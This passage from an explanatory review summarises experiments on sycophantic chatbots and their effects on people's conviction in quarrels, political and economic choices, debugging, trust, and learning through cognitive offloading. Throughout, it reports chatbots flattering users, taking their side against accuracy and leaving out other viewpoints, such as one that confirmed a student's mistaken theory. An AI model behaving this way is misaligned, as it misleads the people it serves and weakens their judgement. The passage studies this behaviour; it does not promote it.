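| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live conversation about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

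Psychologists often express such gaps as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. They usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The confidence intervals for the live conversations imply that flattery had a moderate effect on how justified people felt (a d of roughly 0.6) and a small effect on their stated willingness to make amends (roughly 0.25).

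The effects were at least about twice as large in the experiment that used an imagined quarrel and varied the reply's tone. This is probably because participants had only a short description of the quarrel and the reply to go on. Someone who remembers a real argument and has known the other person for years has more information to weigh against a chatbot's opinion.

The imagined quarrels have the advantage that the community had already found the poster at fault, so by that standard a participant who felt more justified was making a worse judgement. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was right. Some participants who felt more justified may have had good reason to, and some who talked to the critical chatbot may have been too hard on themselves.

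The letters that participants wrote to the other person show a similar pattern. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found an apology or admission of fault in 75% of letters from people who had received criticism and 50% of letters from those who had received flattery. The letters are the closest the experiments come to measuring behaviour, although writing an apology in a study is easier than delivering one.

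The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A man describing a quarrel with his sister might read eight replies about his own feelings and none about hers. If this omission explains part of the effect, the chatbot could do harm without saying anything false, because he needed to be reminded how the quarrel looked to her.

### Whether tone or a label makes a difference

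Cheng and colleagues tested whether flattery from a chatbot sways people because it sounds friendly. They wrote each reply in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on how justified participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, which suggests that developers could not solve the problem by making chatbots more formal.

The researchers also gave participants identical replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Those who believed a person had written the advice rated its quality higher and trusted it more. Their trust in the adviser's integrity, for example, was about a point higher on a seven-point scale. The flattering reply still had much the same effect on both groups, so thinking less of the AI's advice did not make participants more resistant to it.

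This result suggests that people don't automatically allow for a chatbot's bias. But the label told participants only that an AI had written the reply, not that AI systems tend to take the user's side. The experiment did not test a specific warning, which might work better.

Flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, and many described the flattering chatbots as "fair" or "honest". The researchers did not assign people to see the adviser as objective, so it is unclear whether an appearance of objectivity makes flattery more dangerous. People may instead call an adviser objective because it has just told them they were right.

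### What happens when the comparison is a neutral AI

The percentages in the *Science* paper imply that average conviction after the live conversations was about 4.2 in the criticised group and 5.2 in the flattered one. Since the experiment had no neutral group, some or all of that gap may have come from the criticism.

A later team, which included Cheng and her co-author Cinoo Lee, built a neutral chatbot for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. To try to keep people from reading supposedly neutral replies as support, the team had one model draft a reply without instructions to take a side, then used a second pass to remove any remaining words of approval.

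An extra experiment with 1,099 people compared sycophantic with neutral AI in conflict scenarios. After one conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI were no more inclined to blame the other party than those who had talked to the neutral AI, and no worse at taking that party's perspective. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they could not have chosen these measures after seeing the results.

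This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because people can feel justified without blaming someone else. A woman may decide she was right to leave a party early without thinking any worse of the host. But feeling justified and blaming others are closely related, so if flattery alone strongly distorted how people saw a quarrel, it would probably also make them blame the other person more. The result makes it more plausible that a good part of the gap in the *Science* experiments came from the critical chatbot making people reconsider.

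When 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI, those with the sycophantic AI rated it higher for providing confidence and clarity about what to do next (d = 0.39). They did not rate it significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07).

Another 592 people discussed a problem with an AI and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI were more likely to feel that they had already discussed the problem enough (d = 0.26). They also expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). Both effects are small, and the researchers didn't check whether people went on to have the conversation. The results still bear directly on the premise that AI takes the place of other advisers, because a person who feels she has discussed a problem enough may not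 call the friend who would have told her she was wrong.

### Opinions on public questions

Rathje and colleagues did include a control group in their political experiments, so the rise of 2.68 percentage points in extremity came from agreement and not from an AI that argued back. The rise was small, and the chatbot had been told to agree, unlike ordinary GPT-4o.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, looked for similar effects and mostly did not find them. They made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy first and to hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. Another had no special instructions. A mildly sycophantic version led with agreement and raised concerns gently, and a strongly sycophantic one agreed even when it had doubts.

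These instructions had a large effect on the model's accuracy when a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer. The objective version still ended up right on 82% of questions, compared with 60% for the ordinary version, 45% for the mildly sycophantic one and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

The effects on people were much smaller. Two hundred participants each used one version of the AI to discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Before and after each discussion, they rated their agreement with the proposal and their confidence in that opinion on five-point scales.

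| Version of the AI | Opinion changed | Opinion became stronger | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 36% | 19% | 14% |
| Ordinary | 38% | 28% | 4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 36% | 28% | 7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 39% | 26% | 10% |

People changed their opinion in about the same proportion of discussions with each version of the chatbot. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points across the experiment, again with no significant difference between the versions. People may become surer of an opinion by talking about it, or by answering the same question twice. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it could not separate these explanations.

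The objective AI lowered people's confidence more often than the ordinary version did. After adjusting for other factors, Naveed and Fain estimated that the odds of a fall were about five times as high, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14. The strongly sycophantic version also produced more than twice as many falls as the ordinary one. If agreement kept confidence up, it should have produced the fewest, so the objective version's result may not reflect the correction that agreeable AI is supposed to remove. When the researchers corrected for having tested several outcomes, the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

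This null result does not count much against Rathje and colleagues, because the experiment was too small to detect effects of the size they reported. A shift of 2.68% of a five-point scale is about a tenth of a point. Since participants could move only in whole points, a shift that size would require one person in ten to move by one point. Each version had only about 150 discussions, so the rate at which opinions changed could have differed by about ten percentage points between two versions without being statistically significant. Participants also exchanged an average of only 3.4 messages with the AI in each discussion. The experiment is good evidence that an agreeable chatbot does not cause large swings of opinion in a few minutes, but weak evidence about small ones.

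An earlier experiment points to a similar conclusion. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a version of GPT-4o. Some versions adopted the participant's opinion and argued for it, while others gave both sides throughout. Some versions of each kind also praised the participant. The conversations had no significant overall effect on attitudes, and most people ended within a point of where they had started on a seven-point scale.

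Sun and Wang suggest that the agreeing chatbots reinforced people's opinions. They count 68% to 73% of participants as reinforced by a chatbot that agreed, compared with 57% to 60% by a balanced one. However, this count includes people whose attitudes stayed the same, and the average change was, if anything, slightly smaller with the agreeing chatbots. The agreeing chatbots may have left people's opinions unchanged, while hearing both sides shifted the opinions of a few.

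The objective version in Naveed and Fain's experiment also had the lowest share of people whose opinions became stronger, while the ordinary and sycophantic versions had similar shares. Neither pattern is conclusive, but both fit the idea that agreement does harm more by failing to weaken opinions than by strengthening them. On questions such as the four-day week, though, nobody can say whether it is better to hold an opinion less strongly.

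### Tasks with right and wrong answers

A technical task removes that difficulty because researchers can check the results. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, 24 novices, all undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning, each tried to repair two faulty programs. They used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a chatbot that corrected mistakes for the other. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. In one program, for example, the data contained ten times as many examples of one group as of the other, so the program learned too little about the smaller group.

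After 10 to 15 minutes with the corrective chatbot, the students had achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement. With the sycophantic chatbot they achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. The effect size, based on the difference between each student's two scores, was about 0.7, although individual results varied widely.

One student began with a mistaken theory, and the sycophantic chatbot confirmed it and supplied irrelevant code. The student spent several more rounds trying to make the code run, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Correction did not always work. Another student insisted that a program was not overfitting (learning the quirks of its examples so closely that it does badly on new ones). The corrective chatbot explained that it was overfitting, but the student ignored the advice and rated the chatbot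 as unreliable.

Before and after each task, the students also rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certain it was false) to 100 (certain it was true). The researchers scored how much confidence the students placed in the right answers. The corrective chatbot significantly improved this score, mainly by weakening or reversing mistaken beliefs, but the sycophantic one did not. Sycophancy lowered scores by about 22 points, though by much less among students who used chatbots heavily.

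But the number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, and neither had a significant effect on beliefs that were right to begin with. The sycophantic chatbot therefore didn't talk students out of what they knew, but it also didn't correct their mistakes.

The experiment shows how much more a well-informed tutor can achieve than a sycophantic one, but it also probably overstates what people would gain from a less sycophantic version of an ordinary product. A hidden model that had seen the solutions worked out which of the student's beliefs were mistaken and told both chatbots. One used this information to correct the student, and the other was told to agree anyway. An ordinary chatbot has no answer key, so it would often miss the mistake even if it were willing to contradict the user.

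In pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved much alike when students simply asked what was wrong with the code, so the researchers had students write down their own theories first and encouraged them to start from these. The harm in this experiment therefore depended on people revealing what they believed, which gave the agreeable chatbot something to agree with.

Naveed and Fain found no such harm in a writing task. They asked 198 people to draft two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants then revised each draft after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions of the AI. The AI was instructed not to write the emails for them. Another AI model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which version had given the feedback.

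The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average. After adjusting for the quality of people's first drafts, the researchers found no significant difference between the versions of the AI. The uncertainty was about 0.16 points either way, so a large effect is unlikely. People who had worked with the objective AI added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic version, but they did not get better grades. Since nobody revised without an AI, some of the improvement may have come from looking at the email a second time.

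The two tasks differ in how much users needed to be contradicted. Most adults can write a passable complaint about headphones, and a flattering assistant can still suggest useful details such as the order number. The students with the faulty programs were pursuing wrong theories and could not make progress until they gave them up. Sycophancy may do little damage when a user is roughly on the right track but a great deal when the user is badly mistaken. One experiment with 24 people and another with easy emails can only suggest this, but we would expect it from the definition of sycophancy.

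### Trust

People seem to like agreeable AI, which matters because users who trust a chatbot will come back to it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who received flattery rated the AI 6 to 8% higher for competence and 6 to 9% higher for integrity than those who received criticism. The flattered participants were also 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

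This comparison is again with an AI that disapproved of what people had done, which few people like. Naveed and Fain, however, could compare sycophantic versions with an ordinary one. In the discussions of public questions, participants rated their trust in the ordinary AI at 4.26 out of 5 and in the objective one at 3.73. They also found the objective AI less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, despite its instructions to be respectful. Participants marked the AI down for challenging them, but they did not rate either of the more flattering, sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

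The ordinary version was already quite agreeable. In tests with two possible answers, it chose the one that matched the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. A developer might therefore gain nothing in users' ratings by making such a model more flattering, but could expect lower ratings after making it more candid. That would help keep existing models agreeable even if nobody wanted to make them more flattering.

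Flattery can also reduce users' trust in a chatbot. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an early experiment with 100 participants, the chatbot agreed with users about facts even when they were wrong. People who used it chose to trust it only 58% of the time, and said at the end that they trusted it less than before. Perhaps they noticed the errors, which is easier with facts than with advice about a quarrel.

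Sun and Wang found that praise changed how people reacted to a chatbot's agreement. Participants rated a chatbot that praised them as more authentic when it gave both sides than when it agreed with them (4.03 against 3.55 on a seven-point scale), but they rated a chatbot with a neutral tone as more authentic when it agreed (4.09 against 3.71). Perceived authenticity predicted how much they trusted the chatbot. One man compared the chatbot that praised and agreed with him to a "yes man". Another, whose chatbot agreed without praise, thought it agreed because his arguments were good, not because it was programmed to.

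The difference was small, and participants barely noticed that the praising chatbots were more complimentary than the others. There is a similar hint in the imagined quarrels, however, where flattery raised trust in the AI's integrity less when the AI's style was warm. If obvious praise puts people on their guard, the sycophancy users complain about may be less dangerous than plain agreement in a sober tone, which they mistake for an independent opinion. But lower trust may not protect them, because in the same quarrels the warm style did not weaken the effect of flattery on people's conviction that they were right.

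### What one conversation can show

The experiments on quarrels recorded how justified people felt just after a conversation and what they said they intended to do. Such feelings can fade overnight. A participant who was reluctant to apologise in the experiment may have apologised a few days later, perhaps after talking to somebody else.

Only a test on a different quarrel, some time later and without a chatbot, could show that a person has become a worse judge of quarrels. A changed opinion about one quarrel is not enough. The quiz in *Invisible Saboteurs* comes closest to testing unaided judgement, because the students had to answer from their own understanding. But they took it minutes after the conversation, and it concerned the program they had just been working on. It could therefore show that they had failed to learn something, but not that they had lost an ability they already had.

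A single conversation can still do harm if someone acts on it before the effect wears off. For example, a tenant who is told that his plan to withhold rent sounds fair may send his landlord a letter that evening. He will still owe the rent, even though the conversation hasn't made him any worse at reading a lease.

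## The case that agreeable AI still improves decisions

Agreeable AI assistants often give flattery and information in the same reply. An assistant could approve of a tenant's plan to withhold his rent, for example, and still mention that many leases forbid it and that his landlord may charge a late fee. If he hadn't known this, he might pay after all. Some researchers think the information usually matters more than the flattery, so people decide better with an agreeable assistant than they would alone.

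Economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They suggest three reasons why the benefit of an AI's information might outweigh the harm of its flattery. First, someone who leans towards a choice has probably already thought of the main arguments for it, so hearing them again changes little, while a single argument against it may be new. Second, a little validation may make people more willing to listen. Third, people may learn to discount an AI's approval, much as employers discount a top grade from a college that gives top grades to everyone.

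First, mathematical models of sycophancy may overstate its effect. In these models, a trusting user treats every supportive message as new evidence. If real people mostly hear points they had already thought of, those messages should affect them less.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each, drawn at random from a set of 30. They took the tasks from an earlier study by other economists so nobody could accuse them of picking tasks to suit their hypothesis. Seven tasks had correct answers, such as working out a tax bill. The rest depended on tastes, values or guesses about the future, such as how to divide $1,000 between a savings account and shares. Most of the tasks could affect participants' earnings.

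In one task, three strangers have $3 each and secretly decide how much to pay into a shared fund. The researchers increase the fund by a fifth and divide it equally among the three. Each person gets back only 40 cents of every dollar they pay in, but if all three pay in their full $3, each ends up with $3.60.

Participants read the rules of a task and said which way they were leaning, for instance towards contributing a significant amount or not much. For each task, they were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, to talk first for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2), or to talk first to a more sycophantic version. The sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Every conversation opened with a ready-made message that stated the participant's leaning, and most people sent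 it unedited.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 possible arguments and had another language model record which ones the chatbot raised. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. On average, 62% of its arguments took the participant's side, but 38% did not.

### How the conversations changed people's choices

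Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether the chatbot polarised choices, that is, pushed people who lean in opposite directions further apart. Suppose that, without a chatbot, people who lean towards contributing a lot to the shared fund pay in $2.20 on average and people who lean towards contributing little pay in $0.80, a gap of $1.40. If the two groups pay in $2.05 and $0.95 after talking to a chatbot, the gap has shrunk to $1.10 and the chatbot has depolarised their choices. If agreement simply pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, the gap would grow.

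Across the 30 tasks, the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size without a chatbot. People on both sides moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap was smaller in 25 tasks, but the change was statistically significant in only ten of them, even by a lenient standard. By the same standard, the chatbot significantly widened the gap in one task, in which people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee.

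People also made better decisions in tasks with a correct answer, with errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a conversation with the ordinary chatbot than with no AI. They became more certain that they had chosen well, by 0.14 standard deviations in those tasks and 0.12 in the others.

Two of the published conversations concern the shared fund. In one, a participant leaned towards contributing little. The ordinary chatbot called this tempting but pointed out that everyone would lose if they all thought the same way. It later worked out the payoffs, including that contributing nothing would earn the participant the most whatever the others did, and suggested a moderate contribution as a compromise. The participant contributed $1.61. In the other, the more sycophantic version praised a participant with the same leaning for trusting past experience, and that participant contributed nothing.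 Two hand-picked conversations can't show what was typical, but the first illustrates how a chatbot can express sympathy for a plan and still give someone reasons to change it.

The more sycophantic version devoted 77% of its arguments to the participant's side. With it, the gap between the two groups was almost the same as with no AI, so the added flattery cancelled most of the depolarisation. But even a chatbot instructed to build up people's confidence did not, on average, push their choices further the way they already leaned.

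This comparison also counts against two other explanations. One is that any conversation gives people time to reconsider, but the more sycophantic conversations lasted just as long and had almost no effect on the gap. The other is that people notice flattery and react against it, but then the more flattering chatbot should have depolarised choices more. The balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than the chatbot's level of flattery did. That agrees with the experiments on quarrels, in which a warm tone made no significant difference.

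### What experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann described their design to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the result. Of these, 84.7% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. But 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to polarise choices, and it depolarised them instead. Only six people predicted both that this would happen and that greater sycophancy would weaken the effect.

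Most experts in the survey expected some harm in exactly these tasks, which helps to answer the complaint that the tasks were too dull for flattery to do any harm. But they may not have expected much, since the 110 who went on to make predictions for individual tasks expected polarisation of only 0.08 standard deviations on average.

### Whether chatbots outside the experiment are worse

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether the ordinary chatbot in their experiment was less sycophantic than the ones people use at home. They sent their 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. All the models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the deliberately sycophantic version. Sycophancy has shown no significant upward trend since 2024.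 Even if the slight rise in the data were real, models would take about ten years to reach the level of the deliberately sycophantic version.

These figures come from first replies to questions about economic decisions. In the Pander Score tests, models differed widely and deferred much more when users assigned a task than when they discussed a claim. The participants' chatbot was therefore typical for the questions they asked, but people who want a letter drafted may get much more agreement.

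Participants in this experiment rated the more sycophantic version of the model as slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although that difference was of borderline significance. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies have already found roughly the amount of validation people like. These preferences give developers no reason to add flattery or to remove what is already there.

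The chatbot did not polarise participants' choices more in the tasks where they wanted its help. If it had, people might also harm themselves by consulting AI on the questions where it misleads them. Before each decision except the last, participants said whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about the current task or save the conversation for a later one. They asked for help more often with complex tasks and tasks that had correct answers, and less often with moral ones.

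Frequent users were no more vulnerable either. The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, and by 0.10 among everyone else. This is mildly reassuring about long-term use, but people chose how often to use AI, and frequent users may have been better at getting information from it from the start.

### Correction from events, other people and AI

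The argument that judgement drifts holds only if agreeable AI replaces other sources of correction, and many of those remain in ordinary life. The tenant's landlord will write to him about the missing rent, an investor will see the price of her shares fall, and most people have at least one relative who will tell them they are wrong. This is partly consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which people most wanted a chatbot's advice on questions with correct answers, where events are most likely to expose a mistake.

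However, the experiment did not follow participants afterwards, when events could have corrected them. Some evidence also suggests that a sycophantic conversation makes people feel they have already discussed a problem enough. Longer studies are needed to find out whether they then consult others less.

AI can also correct false beliefs directly. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot then argued against the theory by answering each person's reasons. Belief fell by unusually large amounts (d = 0.79 and 1.15 in two experiments), and the change lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought evidence could do little to change such beliefs.

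The same three researchers later ran two more experiments of this kind. In the one that used a newer model, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a scale from 0 to 100 (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*). It fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to a chatbot about something unrelated. Of the people who began on the "true" side of the scale, 23% ended on the "false" side after discussing the belief, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated conversation.

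Costello and colleagues also removed parts of the treatment one at a time to see which mattered. A chatbot that presented facts without trying to persuade worked about as well as the original, with a reduction of 11.6 points, compared with 10.9 for the original. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the reduction was only 3.8 points, so the facts seem to account for most of the effect. Building rapport had no detectable association with success. The experiment could detect only large differences, but its results lend little support to the idea that validation makes people more open to correction.

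The main limitation of these experiments for the debate about sycophancy is that the chatbots had instructions to contradict the user. The experiments show that people will accept correction from an AI, but not that an agreeable AI will offer any.

However, a chatbot may not need to argue with people to improve their judgement. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people spent ten minutes questioning a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the opposing American party. Afterwards they estimated the other side's views on environmental policy more accurately than before (d = 0.46). The chatbot had not been told to challenge them. It gave them information about what other people thought, which they wanted to learn or had at least been instructed to learn.

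AI can also correct people's false beliefs without improving their judgement. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) reports that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not give them a lasting ability to recognise it themselves.

### Whether the decisions were really better

Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice "tends to improve rather than distort judgment". Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they recorded decisions that people made just after a chatbot had helped them. Somebody who gets closer to the right tax bill because a chatbot explained the tax bands may or may not manage the next one alone. The effect on choices showed no trend over the ten tasks, but the session took about an hour, which is too short to show what months of use would do.

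Whether depolarisation is an improvement is also unclear in the 23 tasks without a verifiable answer. The participant who gave $1.61 to the shared fund moved away from the choice that would have earned the most money. Whether that was a good decision depends on whether the participant cared about the group. Chatbots often suggest compromises, which would bring opposing groups closer together even if the compromises weren't sensible. Movement did help in the tasks with correct answers, where errors became smaller, but those were only seven of the 30.

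The headline figure also depends partly on three tasks that offered only two options, such as whether to cooperate with a partner. If a conversation merely confuses someone who leans towards cooperating, they can only switch to not cooperating, so confusion alone would narrow the gap. When the researchers replaced these choices with ratings of how certain people were, the overall effect dropped from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations but remained statistically significant. On this measure, the effect in moral tasks was 0.07, which is small enough to be due to chance, though it did not differ significantly from the effect in other tasks. The evidence for depolarisation is therefore weakest on moral questions, which worry critics of sycophancy most.

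The rise in confidence is the hardest result to interpret. On tasks with correct answers, people using the ordinary chatbot became more accurate and more certain, so at least some of their extra certainty was probably justified. But the figures of 0.12 and 0.14 standard deviations measure different things, the size of errors and how sure people felt, so their similarity doesn't show that certainty rose by the right amount.

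Conlon and Schwardmann treat greater certainty as a sign that people found the chatbot informative. Their more sycophantic version casts doubt on this.

| Change compared with no AI, in standard deviations | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, tasks with correct answers | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Certainty, tasks with correct answers | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |
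| Gap in confidence between opposite leanings | −0.05 | +0.12 |

The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty at least as much as the ordinary one, and significantly more in the tasks without correct answers. But its estimated reduction in errors was smaller and could have been zero. A simpler calculation gives a reduction of 0.10, so the difference between the chatbots is uncertain. People can evidently gain certainty from reassurance as well as from information.

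The last row of the table is also relevant to the fear of overconfidence. It shows the gap between the two groups in their confidence that the right choice lay on one side or the other. The more sycophantic chatbot significantly widened this gap. Participants felt surer of the direction they had started in, but they made almost the same choices as they would have made alone. The ordinary chatbot did not have this effect.

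### Why other experiments found harm

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which one conversation with an agreeable AI left people more convinced they were right or less able to solve a problem. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the experiments compared different things.

| Experiment | Agreeable AI | Compared with | Result for the agreeable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann, economic choices | Ordinary | No AI | Choices less polarised, smaller errors |
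| Conlon and Schwardmann, economic choices | Deliberately sycophantic | No AI | Choices unchanged, confidence more polarised |
| Rathje and colleagues, political issues | Ordinary | Control group | No significant change in extremity |
| Rathje and colleagues, political issues | Deliberately sycophantic | Control group | Slightly more extreme attitudes |
| Cheng and colleagues, quarrels | Deliberately sycophantic | AI that disapproved | More conviction of being right |
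| Batista and Griffiths, number rule | Ordinary | AI that gave random examples | Fewer people found the rule |
| *Invisible Saboteurs*, faulty programs | Deliberately sycophantic | AI that corrected mistakes | Much less progress |

An agreeable AI can be better than no AI and worse than a more candid one. A student might score 60 on a test without a tutor, 65 with a tutor who agrees with too much and 75 with a tutor who points out mistakes. An experiment comparing the agreeable tutor with no tutor would find a gain of five points, and one comparing the two tutors would find that students scored ten points lower with the agreeable one. Both results would be correct, but the first bears on whether people should use the agreeable tutor at all, and the second on whether it should be improved.

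The strength of the instructions explains another part of the disagreement. The deliberately sycophantic version looks worse than the ordinary one in both Rathje and colleagues' political conversations and the economic tasks. The results for the sycophantic version are also fairly consistent across the two experiments when we compare similar measures. Political attitudes became more extreme, and confidence in one's leaning, the nearest equivalent in the economic tasks, also polarised, although economic choices did not change.

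The type of question probably matters too. In the economic tasks, the chatbot could get the rules from the user and do the sums, so it could say "that makes sense" and still show that a dollar in the shared fund returns 40 cents. The number-rule task was harder for an agreeable assistant to help with, because people needed examples that did not fit their guesses. But every participant in that task used some kind of chatbot, so we don't know whether people would have done better alone.

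A chatbot has even less to contribute in a personal quarrel, because it knows only what the user has told it, and flattering replies tend to leave out the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues also found that ordinary models affirm users' actions more often than people do, so the effects of the deliberately sycophantic chatbot may partly carry over to everyday products. People also have more at stake in being right about a sister than about a shared fund they have just heard of, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where someone's identity or pride is involved. To settle the matter, researchers would need to take people with real quarrels, let some talk to an ordinary chatbot and others to nobody, and compare how many in each group make up.

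## The case that the harm comes from handing over the thinking

Some researchers think the main danger is that people reason less because the AI does it for them. In their view, the same would happen with an AI that was always right or often disagreed. The dispute so far has instead mostly been about how often an AI sides with the user and what else it tells people.

Suppose the tenant pastes his lease into a chatbot and asks whether he may withhold the last month's rent. The chatbot correctly tells him he may not, and he pays. It has contradicted him and saved him a late fee. But he still hasn't read the lease, and when he signs another next year, he will be no better at finding the clause that matters. If he once knew how to read a lease, he may be out of practice by then.

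Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people use a tool for a mental task they would otherwise do themselves. People did this with shopping lists and calculators long before chatbots, and it is often sensible. It becomes harmful when they need the ability again, or need it to notice that the tool is wrong.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with mentors. A good mentor sometimes refuses to solve a student's problem because the student would learn more by struggling with it, but chatbots almost never do. This is a different complaint from sycophancy, because a chatbot could point out every mistake a student makes and then do the problem for her.

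### How it could weaken judgement

People who let an AI do a task get less practice at it. They may lose a skill they had or fail to learn a new one, even if the AI never makes a mistake. Only a test of their unaided judgement would reveal this.

People may also check less carefully. An editor who used to read every line may start to skim once she knows a machine has checked the text. Her results won't suffer until the machine misses something, so researchers test for this effect by giving people wrong answers and counting how many they accept. She can miss a mistake this way without having lost the ability to find it.

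People may also mistake the AI's competence for their own. Someone who has solved 20 equations with a chatbot may believe they can now solve equations on their own. This overconfidence makes the loss of practice worse because they see no reason to practise.

Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of research on students, treats poor memory of the material separately from damage to analysis and reasoning. Someone might forget most of an essay that a chatbot helped her write and still reason as well as before.

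### What people can do once the AI is gone

The strongest evidence comes from trials in which researchers randomly decide who gets AI help and later test everyone without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports one such trial in a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised without AI, some with an ordinary chatbot, and others with a tutor-like version that gave hints without revealing the answer.

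KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test that followed. The hints in the tutor version removed this loss. Pupils who used it solved 127% more practice problems, but did only about as well on the test as pupils who had worked alone.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. The result is good evidence that the harm depends on how much of the work an AI does. Correction may also have played a part, because a tutor that gives hints also helps pupils see where they went wrong. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the pupils who used AI, including the high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. One would expect this if they had mistaken the chatbot's competence for their own.

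In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested adults learning a skill for their work. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All of them could search the web, and half could also ask an assistant built on GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

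The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (d = 0.74) and did not work significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, although 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program fails. During the tasks, the median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by running into errors and fixing them on their own.

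The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to check or fix their programs, were slower than the others and averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more able ones may have asked better questions.

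Unlike the Turkish pupils, the programmers in the AI group seem to have known that they had learned less. They rated their learning lower than the others rated theirs, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. However, they gave these ratings after the quiz, which may have shown them how little they knew.

### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues studied persistence as well as ability. In their first experiment, adults worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had an assistant built on GPT-5, which the researchers had supplied with the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" would get the right one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to work on alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

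A second experiment repeated this with improvements, and a third used reading-comprehension practice questions for an American college entrance test. The table shows how people did on the final three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
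| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

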